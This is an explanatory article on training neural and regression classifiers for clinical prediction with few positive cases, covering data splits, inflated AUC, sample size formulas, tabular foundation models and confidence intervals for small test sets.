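# Training neural classifiers on few positive cases without a validation set: overfitting and inflated test AUC in clinical prediction

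## Training, validation and test sets, and what the AUC measures

A clinical prediction model uses measurements on a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some outcome later. These models used to be regression equations with a handful of predictors, and many still are. Over the past decade, medical researchers have also built them from neural networks, which can take in a whole scan or heart tracing and often contain millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers set those numbers using patients whose outcome they already know, and patients who had the outcome are often scarce. Having few of them makes the network worse and makes it harder to find out how much worse, because the same few patients are needed both to build the network and to measure its performance.

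Suppose a hospital has scans from 200 patients, 40 of whom turned out to have the disease. These 40 are the positive cases, or events, and the other 160 are negative. Researchers randomly set aside 60 patients, 12 of them positive, and train a network on the remaining 140, 28 of them positive, without a validation set. They report that the training settings were "as in our previous work" and that the AUC on the 60 patients was 0.86. The AUC measures how well the network ranks patients with the disease above those without it.

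The example is invented, but its scale is typical. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, a 2026 review of 22 imaging studies on a type of lung nodule, found a median test set of about 90 nodules, and many of the networks had millions of weights. How far the 0.86 can be trusted depends mostly on details that the phrase "as in our previous work" may not cover.

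### Weights, hyperparameters, epochs and seeds

A neural network computes a score from its input through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts from random weights or from weights fitted earlier on other images. The software runs a small batch of training patients through the network, measures how far the scores are from the known outcomes (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. After 50 epochs in the example, the software has adjusted the weights to the same 28 positive patients 50 times.

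Hyperparameters are settings that people or an automated search choose and that the network does not learn as weights. They include the size of each weight update (the learning rate), the number of patients in a batch, the size of the network and the number of epochs. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* also counts decisions about preparing the data. There are more hyperparameters than most papers report. *Hyperparameter selection for dataset‐constrained semantic segmentation* puts the number at "dozens", some of them set without anyone realizing they had made a choice, and warns against relying entirely on previous experience to pick one combination.

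A single hyperparameter can matter a good deal. In a pilot run for *Comparing Lightweight Models for Physician-Consensus Pharyngitis Classification from Primary-Care Smartphone Images*, a 2026 study of throat photographs, several networks trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 reached their lowest validation loss after one epoch. Further training only worsened their performance on patients outside the training set. The researchers cut the rate to 0.0001 and changed no other training setting in response.

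The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the patients, and often the random division of patients into sets. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. *Optimizing Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* (2025) trained each network three times with the same hyperparameters and data splits, changing only the seed, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the three test results.

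### What each set is for

*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definitions of training, validation and test sets to a 1996 textbook by the statistician Brian Ripley. Researchers fit the model's weights to data from the patients in the training set. They use a separate group of patients, the validation or tuning set, to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. They use a third group, the test set, only to measure the finished model's performance.

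*Explainable artificial intelligence-based classification of asthma and COPD*, a 2026 study of lung scans, illustrates this division. The researchers fitted weights on 113 patients. They trained one of their networks for at most 40 epochs, checked it on 20 validation patients every two epochs, and stopped early if the validation loss had not fallen for five checks in a row. They kept the version with the highest accuracy on those 20 patients, and only then evaluated it on 30 test patients. Even here, the choice of version rested on little evidence, because one more correct answer among 20 patients raises accuracy by five percentage points.

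The fewer cases there are in the smaller group, the fewer are available for validation. *Deep-learning prediction of breast cancer hormone receptor status from CEM*, a study using contrast-enhanced mammograms, had 105 patients, only 17 of whom had tumors without hormone receptors. The split put 11 of these 17 in the training set, three in the validation set and three in the test set. With only three such patients for validation, it is hard to tell a good stopping point for training from a lucky one. Moving them to the training set would have raised the number there from 11 to 14. Researchers drop the validation set mainly to gain such cases for training, which is a reasonable motive.

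### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, "validation" means tuning, but in medicine it has long meant checking a finished tool, which machine learning researchers call testing. Both usages now appear in the same journals. Walston and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on detecting diabetic eye disease, which has a "tuning set" and a "validation set". A later attempt to reproduce the work renamed them "validation set" and "test set", respectively.

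Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, measured how often papers use the word to mean tuning and how often they use it to mean testing. They examined 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images, drawn from two systematic reviews, all of which used "validation" for some step of development. The word meant only tuning in 118 papers (58.7%), only testing in 74 (36.8%) and both in nine (4.5%). Usage hardly differed between medical and non-medical journals. Accuracy tends to be higher on tuning data than on outside patients, so a reader who mistakes a tuning result for a test result is likely to overrate the model. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often readers make that mistake.

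Readers can also mistake a test set for a validation set. In *Detection of hypoplastic left heart syndrome anatomy from cardiovascular magnetic resonance images*, a study of a rare heart defect, researchers judged their sample too small for a separate test set. They fixed the hyperparameters and used cross-validation. They divided the cases into five parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other four and measured its performance on that part. They called the held-out parts "validation datasets", although these parts served as test sets.

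The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting prediction models, is the guideline most relevant to such studies. It avoids the word "validation". It uses the term "evaluation data" for what others call test data, and requires that none of the patients in it were used to train, tune or choose a model. In what follows, "validation set" always means the tuning set. The established term "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from another place or time.

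### The AUC as a ranking probability

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots the share of positives a model catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area and the ranking probability are the same number, and the ranking version is much easier to compute by hand.

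The AUC is an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative patient. A pair counts as 1 if the positive patient has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 if the negative patient has the higher score.

For example, three positive patients with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four negative patients with scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 form 12 pairs of one positive and one negative patient.

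| Positive patient | against 0.7 | against 0.4 | against 0.3 | against 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The total is 9½, and 9½ divided by 12 is 0.79. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation for one reader's ratings of 109 head scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The total for the 2,958 pairs was 2,642 points, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

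An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive patient scores higher than every negative one. The small table also shows that a single patient can change the AUC substantially. If the third positive patient had scored 0.75 instead of 0.4, the AUC would have been 11/12, or 0.92. The test set in the 200-patient study has 12 × 48 = 576 pairs, but each positive patient is in 48 of them and so can change the AUC by up to 1/12, or about 0.08.

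### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then appear to be at almost none.

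The AUC also does not depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. This lets researchers compare AUCs from hospitals with different proportions of sick patients, but doctors acting on a positive result need to know how often it is correct, which varies with prevalence. Suppose a model has the same AUC at two hospitals, and at both it catches 80% of the sick and correctly clears 80% of the healthy. If 20% of patients are sick, as in the 200-patient study, half of its positive results are correct. If 2% are sick, about one in 13 is correct.

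The AUC also doesn't include a decision threshold, the probability above which doctors act. For ADNEX a common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumor properly treated. Clinicians cited by Van Calster and colleagues would accept any threshold from 5% to 40%. Choosing one is a medical judgment that no AUC can replace, however high. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an AUC above which a model counts as "useful", though they still recommend reporting the AUC with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit.

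### Four AUCs for one network

Even as a measure of ranking, "the AUC" of a network can mean four different numbers.

| Quantity | Patients it comes from | How it compares with the AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent AUC | The training patients themselves | Too high, often by a lot when cases are few |
| Validation AUC | Patients kept out of weight fitting but used to choose settings | Usually too high for the settings that won |
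| Test AUC | Patients with no part in the weights or the settings | Right on average, but scattered |
| AUC in new patients | All patients of the same kind, including future ones | The target, which nobody observes directly |

Optimism is the amount by which a reported AUC exceeds the model's AUC in new patients of the same kind. One cause is overfitting, in which the model fits chance features of the training patients that do not recur in new ones. But a badly overfitted network tested on patients who were not used for training or model selection will get a low AUC that is not optimistic.

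Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how small samples inflate the apparent AUC, which is measured on the same patients used to fit the model. They used data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and predicted death by logistic regression from four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. Fitted on all the patients, the model had an AUC of 0.815. They then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, starting from 200 patients, which would include about 30 deaths. In the small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high.

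They also split each sample 70/30, the same proportions as in the invented study, so that 200 patients gave 140 for fitting and 60 for testing. The AUC in the 60 test patients varied widely, but on average it was below 0.815. This is expected, because a model fitted on 140 patients is worse than one fitted on 20,207. The test set therefore did not inflate the AUC on average. A network has far more freedom to overfit than a regression with 14 predictors, so its apparent AUC is likely to be further off.

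The validation AUC tends to fall between the training and test AUCs. Researchers don't fit the weights to the validation patients, but they choose the settings that do best on them, and some of that success is luck. The best single-scan network in *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, a study of 582 patients with brain tumors, had an AUC of 0.642 on validation data and 0.553 on test data, which is close to guessing. The order can reverse, because in small sets chance can easily outweigh the bias from choosing settings on the validation patients. In *Effects of deep learning on radiologists' and radiology residents' performance*, a study of esophageal cancer, the best network had an AUC of 0.92 on validation data and 0.95 on the test images.

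### What leaving out the validation set does

If the network is fixed before anyone scores the test patients, its test AUC equals its population AUC on average. The population AUC is by definition the expected score of a randomly drawn pair of one positive and one negative patient, with ties counting half. Each of the 576 test pairs is such a draw, so their average score, the test AUC, has the same expected value. The pairs share patients and so are not independent, which increases the standard error but does not change the expected value.

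This argument requires that the test patients played no part in producing the network, but it does not require a validation set. If the researchers in the invented study chose every hyperparameter beforehand, trained once and scored the 60 patients once, their test AUC of 0.86 is a noisy but unbiased estimate for patients like those 60. If the borrowed settings suit the new data badly, the network will be poor and its test AUC will tend to be low, as it should.

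Without a validation set, researchers still have to decide how many epochs to train for. Reusing the settings from earlier work may not be enough, because those settings can include a stopping rule that requires validation data. The asthma researchers, for example, trained for at most 40 epochs and stopped when the validation loss stalled. A study without validation patients could not apply that rule. If its researchers instead monitor the AUC on the test patients and report the epoch at which it peaked, the network depends on the test set and the argument above no longer holds. The reported AUC will tend to be too high.

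Published descriptions do not always make clear which of these happened. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of HER2 Status from Whole-Brain MRI* (2026), a study of 135 patients whose breast cancer had spread to the brain, had a validation set of 22 patients in each of five rounds. According to one passage, the researchers chose the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch using only validation patients, and scored each held-out group of 27 only once. But another passage in the same section states that "the held-out fold was used for model selection and final performance evaluation". The study's AUCs are fair estimates if the first passage is correct, but probably inflated if the second is.

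## How many positive cases a model needs

A diagnostic model has to learn how positive patients differ from negative ones, and the size of the smaller group limits how well it can estimate that difference. If a researcher in the 200-patient study compares one blood measurement between the 40 positive and 160 negative patients, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations of that measurement, is √(1/40 + 1/160), or 0.177. Negative patients are usually easy to find, but adding an unlimited number more would reduce the error only to √(1/40), or 0.158. Adding 40 positive patients instead would reduce it to 0.137.

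Statisticians therefore judge a sample by its events per parameter. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) defines this as the smaller of the number of events and the number of non-events, divided by the number of parameters the model estimates. One predictor can require several parameters. A cancer stage with four levels takes three, and a curved effect of age takes at least two.

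Researchers still sometimes count all patients when they should count only those who had the outcome. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a 2026 study of patients having major stomach or esophageal surgery, planned for ten patients per candidate variable and included 115 patients. Only 18 of them had the outcome, so a six-variable model had three events per variable. The researchers acknowledged the error and presented the model as exploratory.

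### The rule of ten and the shrinkage criterion

The standard advice was long to have at least ten events per candidate variable, a rule from a 1996 paper by Peduzzi and colleagues. It would allow the 200-patient study four variables. The evidence for this rule is thin. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) noted that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported it. Their own simulations showed that the problems of a low ratio also depend on other factors, such as the total number of patients. Other researchers had recommended from fewer than ten to as many as 50 events per variable.

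Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replaced the rule with a calculation based on how much a model will overfit. An overfitted regression gives predictions that are too extreme, and one remedy is to multiply all its coefficients by a number below 1, the global shrinkage factor. They give the example of a model for one-year mortality in patients with diabetes starting dialysis. Its developers had 394 patients, 84 of whom died. They estimated a factor of 0.903 and multiplied every coefficient by it, which reduced the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570.

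Researchers planning a study need to predict this factor before they have data. Riley and colleagues start from an older approximation, S = 1 − p/LR. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the training patients than a model that gives everyone the average risk. A predictor that is pure noise still raises LR by about 1 on average. So p/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that chance alone would produce, and a factor of 0.9 means that this share is a tenth. Riley and colleagues then express LR through the number of patients and the model's R², correct the R² for overfitting, and solve for n:

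n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of patients needed to develop the model | To be found |
| p | Number of candidate parameters, including any that the researchers try and later drop | 10 |
| S | Shrinkage factor to aim for; 1 would mean no overfitting | 0.9 |
| R² | Cox–Snell R² expected in new patients, a version of "variance explained" for yes/no outcomes | 0.1 |
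| ln | Natural logarithm | |

With these values, R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178. Multiplying by S − 1 = −0.1 gives 0.01178, and dividing the 10 parameters by this product gives 849. The model therefore needs about 850 patients, or 170 events if 20% of patients have the disease.

Each parameter requires about 85 patients, or 17 events. So 200 patients with 40 events support two parameters, and the 140 training patients with 28 events support only one. Fitting ten parameters to all 200 patients would give an expected shrinkage factor of about 0.68, so the coefficients would be too large by almost half.

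The required sample size depends heavily on the expected Cox–Snell R². The ten-parameter model needs only 398 patients if the expected R² is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so using an inflated R² from an earlier small study leads to a sample that is too small. The Cox–Snell R² cannot reach 1 for a yes/no outcome. Its maximum is 0.63 at 20% prevalence, and researchers without an estimate usually assume 15% of the maximum, or 0.095.

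The number of events enters the formula through this maximum, which falls as the disease becomes rarer. At 2% prevalence the default R² is only 0.027, and the model needs about 330 patients per parameter instead of 90. The required number of events per parameter also varies. In Riley and colleagues' example, a model with 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1 needs 1,698 patients, which is 8.5 events per parameter if 10% of patients have the outcome and 25.5 if 30% do. For two real models, they found minimums of 4.8 events per parameter (diagnosing Chagas disease) and 23 (recurrent blood clots).

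They add two criteria. One limits the gap between the apparent R² and the R² expected in new patients, and the other requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. With 200 patients and a 20% risk, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, just over the usual target of 5. So the invented study is slightly too small even for a model with no predictors.

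The shrinkage factor mostly concerns calibration. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number does not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC stays the same. But the chance errors that make the coefficients too large on average also distort them relative to one another, which lowers the AUC in new patients. Shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor cannot correct this.

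### Sample sizes for machine learning

For a network with 10,000 weights, the same formula gives 849,000 patients. This is not a literal requirement, because the formula assumes a regression whose parameters are all free to fit the training data as closely as possible. Network training usually stops before reaching the closest fit and often penalizes large weights, so the 10,000 weights behave like a smaller number of free parameters, and there is no agreed way to count them. A large network can also fit every training patient perfectly, including the noise, in which case LR gives no information about the predictors.

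Simulations give a rough estimate of how many positive cases a model needs. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, simulated outcomes for large artificial cohorts based on three real groups of patients with head injuries or head and neck cancer, then fitted five kinds of model to samples of increasing size. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events (positive cases) per variable. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines could need over ten times as many. At over 200 events per variable, their apparent AUC, measured on the training sample, was still more than 0.01 too high.

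This probably overstates the difference. Van der Ploeg and colleagues mostly used default settings, and their criterion penalizes any method that memorizes its training patients, even if it predicts well for new ones. Their random forests did about as well as logistic regression on the validation patients.

*A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for any kind of model. Researchers planning a study list the predictors and obtain a dataset, real or synthetic, that shows how these vary together in the target population. They also specify a reference model based on earlier studies and treat it as the truth. They then draw a sample of the planned size, generate outcomes from the reference model, train a new model on the sample exactly as the study will, and apply it to the whole target population. Repeating this thousands of times gives each patient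 a distribution of predicted risks, which shows how much the prediction depends on which patients were sampled.

Researchers can then compare the trained models with the reference model. Riley and colleagues call the loss in performance "degradation" and distinguish it from optimism. Researchers can limit the average loss or require, for example, a 90% probability that the loss of AUC is below 0.025, which Riley and colleagues call assurance. Assurance is more useful for a team that will collect only one dataset.

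The final version, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026), illustrates the method with regression and random forests for pre-eclampsia. The simulations would be much harder to run for a neural network that reads scans, because researchers would need many realistic scans and would have to train the network thousands of times.

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar software package, pmsims. It estimates how performance rises with sample size and finds the smallest sample at which 80% of simulated models reach the target. The paper compares pmsims with other methods on three examples. In the first, which had ten predictors, a 6.3% event rate and an AUC of 0.82, the estimated sample size for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. For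 the same calibration target, pmsims estimated 3,510 patients and samplesizedev, another simulation package, estimated 940. On average, machine learning models needed five to ten times as many patients as regression.

So these methods don't yet give a researcher a single reliable number. At a 6.3% event rate, 940 and 3,510 patients would include about 59 and 221 events, both more than 40, but the lowest estimate, 200 patients, would include only about 13.

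### What published studies have used

Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, applied the Riley formulas to published cancer models. They found 36 studies in Medline from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes/no outcome. Only one justified its sample size, with a plot showing that the gap between training and validation error had leveled off beyond 200 patients.

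Only 17 of the 36 studies reported enough to calculate the minimum number of events they needed, and five of those met it. The median shortfall was 302 events. Among studies that reported how many events they used for training, the median was 87. Splitting off test patients and dropping incomplete records explain little of the shortfall, because its median would still have been 265 events if the studies had trained on every available patient.

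The true shortfall is probably larger. Tsegaye and colleagues calculated the required sample from each study's reported AUC, and an inflated AUC makes that sample look smaller. When they used the default R² instead, only three studies met the minimum. The formulas are also for regression, while most of these models used more flexible methods, such as random forests and boosted trees. However, the review covers only one month of papers in one specialty, and only three of its 36 studies included a neural network. It also excluded models built on imaging or genetic data alone, so it provides little evidence about networks for scans.

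### Choosing a model with 40 positive cases

Most researchers with 40 positive cases cannot wait until they have 170, but they can choose how much the model has to learn from those 40.

| Model | What it learns from the study's patients | What the researchers must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | One coefficient per parameter | Predictors, type and strength of penalty |
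| Tabular foundation model | No weights; the patients are part of its input | Predictors, model version and its settings |
| Frozen pretrained encoder with a small classifier | The classifier's coefficients | Encoder, classifier and penalty |
| Network trained from scratch | Every weight | Architecture, learning rate, number of epochs and many other settings |

Penalized logistic regression shrinks coefficients by penalizing large ones during fitting. With 40 events, it works best with a few predictors that clinicians chose before seeing the data. It is hard to outperform on ordinary patient records. John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, developed models for dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder on six databases and tested them on eleven. Logistic regression and boosted trees generally had higher AUCs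 than two deep networks, especially on outside data, and the networks needed much more data to match them.

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. The best known, TabPFN, is a large network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. A researcher gives it the training patients' data and outcomes along with the new patients' data, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes in a single pass without updating its weights. Researchers can use it without tuning, which removes the main reason for a validation set.

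In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of childhood anemia, TabPFN had the advantage when the training data included fewer than about 200 children from the target country. At the smallest sample sizes, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's in four countries. Boosted trees caught up as the data grew. Anemia is common in these countries, so 200 children would include more than 40 positive cases.

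*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a rival to TabPFN, includes a test with just 16 records for training and validation combined. Across 220 general datasets, TabICLv2 came second to a version of TabPFN and ahead of all traditional methods. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (2026), a small study, compared three models using the same ten predictors and cross-validation splits. TabPFN had a mean AUC of 0.82, against 0.79 for a random forest and 0.73 for logistic regression. The AUCs varied between splits by 0.05 to 0.10, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

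The advantage largely disappears with more data. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*) compared TabPFN with twelve standard models on twelve clinical tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN did worse than the best standard model on ten of the tasks, mostly by less than 0.02. The comparison is a little unfair to TabPFN because Shaktah and colleagues picked the best standard model for each task after seeing the results.

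*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 23 models tested on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models performed best on the smaller datasets, whether these had few predictors or many. Traditional models compared more favorably with the others when there were many predictors per patient. Across all the datasets, the ten highest-ranked models did not differ significantly.

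A foundation model's probabilities may still be unreliable with 40 events. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) used preregistered simulations of patients with known true risks to compare three untuned foundation models, including TabPFN, with a lightly penalized logistic regression. With 200 patients and about 20 events, the regression's predictions were too extreme. Its median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is ideal, while TabPFN's was near or slightly above 1. But TabPFN's overall calibration error was smaller than the regression's by more than the preset margin only with 200 patients and about six events.

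Even with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, the regression and the two better foundation models were reasonably calibrated in only 63% to 83% of samples. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did worse, largely because a default setting made its predictions more extreme. A study that uses such a model "without tuning" still relies on its developers' settings and should report the model's version.

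These comparisons all use tabular data, where someone has already decided what to measure. The case for deep networks is strongest for raw data such as scans. A scan consists of millions of brightness values, and no single value means much because the same tumor can appear anywhere in the image. Before regression can use a scan, a person or a program must turn it into predictors, which limits the model to what they thought to measure. John and colleagues, whose own results favor regression, note that deep learning has succeeded mainly with images and text.

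Training such a network from scratch on 28 positive scans is harder, since it has to learn to recognize edges, textures and organs as well as the disease. A pretrained encoder is a network that has already learned general features from other images and turns each scan into a list of numbers. If the researchers freeze the encoder, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged, only a small classifier has to learn from their own patients.

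Freezing the encoder doesn't by itself solve the sample size problem. If the encoder produces 512 numbers per scan, an unpenalized logistic regression on them has 512 coefficients and an intercept, and Riley and colleagues' formula would require more than 43,000 patients for the coefficients alone. Researchers need to apply a strong penalty or reduce the 512 numbers to a few without using the outcomes. They could also pass the numbers to a tabular foundation model such as TabICLv2 or TabPFN. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues tried reducing the inputs first on 36 datasets with more than 2,000 predictors, which helped TabICLv2 on 27 of them but TabPFN on only about a quarter.

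Networks trained from scratch can also do well on tables. One called TabM had the third-best average rank of the 21 models that Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues ran on every dataset, but they tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each dataset and chose between them on validation data. Researchers with 40 positive cases and no validation set cannot do this, so they have no reason to expect the same result. An untuned foundation model or a penalized regression with two or three predictors is a better choice for a table of clinical measurements, and a frozen encoder with a heavily penalized classifier is a better choice for scans. In either case, the researchers have to choose the model before they score the test patients.

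## How precise a test AUC is with few positive cases

If the researchers in the 200-patient study choose their model before scoring the test patients, their test AUC is right on average. But they measure it only once, on 12 positive patients, and a different 12 would have given a different AUC. The standard error estimates how much the AUC typically varies between test sets of the same size.

### The standard error of an AUC

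Hanley and McNeil gave a formula that needs only the AUC (A), the number of positive test patients (P) and the number of negative ones (N):

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N)}

Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q1 is the probability that two random positive patients both score higher than the same random negative patient. Q2 is the probability that one random positive patient scores higher than two random negative patients. If the two comparisons were independent, both would equal A². They are larger because a positive patient who outranks one negative patient will probably outrank others too. The expressions for Q1 and Q2 assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found similar standard errors with other distributions.

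For an AUC of 0.80 with 10 positive and 40 negative patients, Q1 is 0.667, Q2 is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 9 × 0.0267 = 0.24 and 39 × 0.0711 = 2.77, which add up to 3.17. Dividing by the 400 pairs gives 0.0079, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.089. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.63 to 0.97, which is wide enough to include both a network of little use and an excellent one.

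If the 400 pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.02. But the pairs share patients, so they estimate the AUC only about as precisely as 20 independent pairs would.

| Positive patients | Negative patients | Standard error at AUC 0.80 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.066 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 160 | 0.044 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
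| 100 | 400 | 0.028 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Having ten times as many negative patients would barely change the standard error, and even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 0.084. Adding ten positive patients would reduce it to 0.066. Most of the 3.17 comes from the last term. After the division, that term is roughly (Q2 − A²)/P, so it depends almost entirely on the number of positives. Halving the standard error takes four times as many positive and negative patients.

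In the 200-patient study, the test AUC of 0.86, measured on 12 positive and 48 negative patients, has a standard error of 0.071 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.00.

A useless classifier has a true AUC of 0.5, and with 10 positive and 40 negative test patients the standard error is 0.103. About one such classifier in six would score 0.60 or more, and about one in 40 would score 0.70 or more. These odds are for a single classifier tested once, and the best of several would often score higher.

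### Ways of making the interval

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval. *A comparison of confidence/credible interval methods* (2017) compared 29 nonparametric methods for calculating these intervals with small samples.

The Hanley–McNeil interval needs no patient-level data, so a reader can calculate it from a published paper. It is less suitable for small samples because it is symmetric. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so estimates of a high AUC tend to err further below the true value than above it. Hanley and McNeil advise against the symmetric interval when the number of equivalent independent pairs, multiplied by 1 − AUC, is below 5. This product is 4 for an AUC of 0.80 with 10 positive and 40 negative patients, and 3.3 for the 200-patient study.

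DeLong's method, probably the most common in medical papers, uses the individual scores. For each positive patient, it calculates the share of negative patients that this patient outranks. For each negative patient, it calculates the share of positive patients who rank higher. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by P, plus the variance of the second set divided by N. In the earlier example of seven patients, where the AUC is 0.79, this gives a standard error of 0.19 and an interval from 0.41 to 1.17. Software usually caps the upper limit at 1.

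A 95% confidence interval should contain the true AUC in 95% of repeated studies, and the percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, simulated tests on 10 positive and 10 negative patients. DeLong's interval had 90% coverage when the true AUC was about 0.76, but only 79% when it was about 0.92. With 100 of each kind of patient, coverage was about 94% in both cases. The new interval they proposed had much lower coverage than DeLong's in the smallest samples.

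One remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit, and convert the ends back. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, tested this with 20 positive and 20 negative patients and a true AUC of 0.9. The untransformed interval contained the true AUC 89% of the time, while the transformed one stayed close to 95%. Applying the same transformation to the Hanley–McNeil standard error shifts the interval for the 200-patient study down from 0.72–1.00 to 0.66–0.95, with little change in width.

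Kottas and colleagues also proposed a simpler interval that uses only the AUC and the total number of patients. It works for balanced groups but not for most clinical data. When one group had nine times as many patients as the other, the interval's median coverage fell to 76%. For 10 positive and 40 negative patients, it gives a standard error of 0.066 instead of 0.089, because it treats all 50 patients as equally informative.

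The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. A program draws patients from the test set at random with replacement until it has a new set of the same size, calculates the AUC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The simplest version takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap can only reuse patients in the test set. With 10 positive patients, a resample leaves out about a third of them on average and repeats others, but never includes a kind of positive patient missing from the original 10.

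*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for computing confidence intervals, including versions of the bootstrap, on 24 imaging tasks with 19 trained models for each type of task. The number of test cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance measure, the task and the method.

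### When the AUC is exactly 1

When every positive test patient scores higher than every negative one, DeLong's method and the bootstrap both give a confidence interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly suggests that the AUC is known exactly. DeLong's method calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. These shares are all 1, so their variance is zero. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of zero, and an interval cannot be calculated on the logit scale because the logit of 1 is infinite.

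Kampf and colleagues found such an interval in real data when they fitted a logistic regression with 648 measurements from heart tracings to predict coronary artery disease. They had only 100 examinations, which they split into training and test patients. The AUC was 1 on the training patients, with an interval from 1 to 1, and 0.378 on the test patients, with a DeLong interval from 0.21 to 0.54.

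A perfect AUC on separate test patients is better evidence, but it still needs a lower confidence limit. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-gene blood signature on 28 patients with septic shock and 25 healthy volunteers and got an AUC of 1.000. Treating the 700 patient-volunteer pairs as independent would have given a confidence interval from 0.995 to 1.000, but they rejected this because the pairs came from only 53 people. Instead, they used 25 pairs that had no people in common. If the true AUC were 0.887, all 25 pairs would be ranked correctly 5% of the time (0.887²⁵ = 0.05), so they reported 0.887 as a one-sided lower limit. This limit is cautious because it ignores most of the 700 comparisons.

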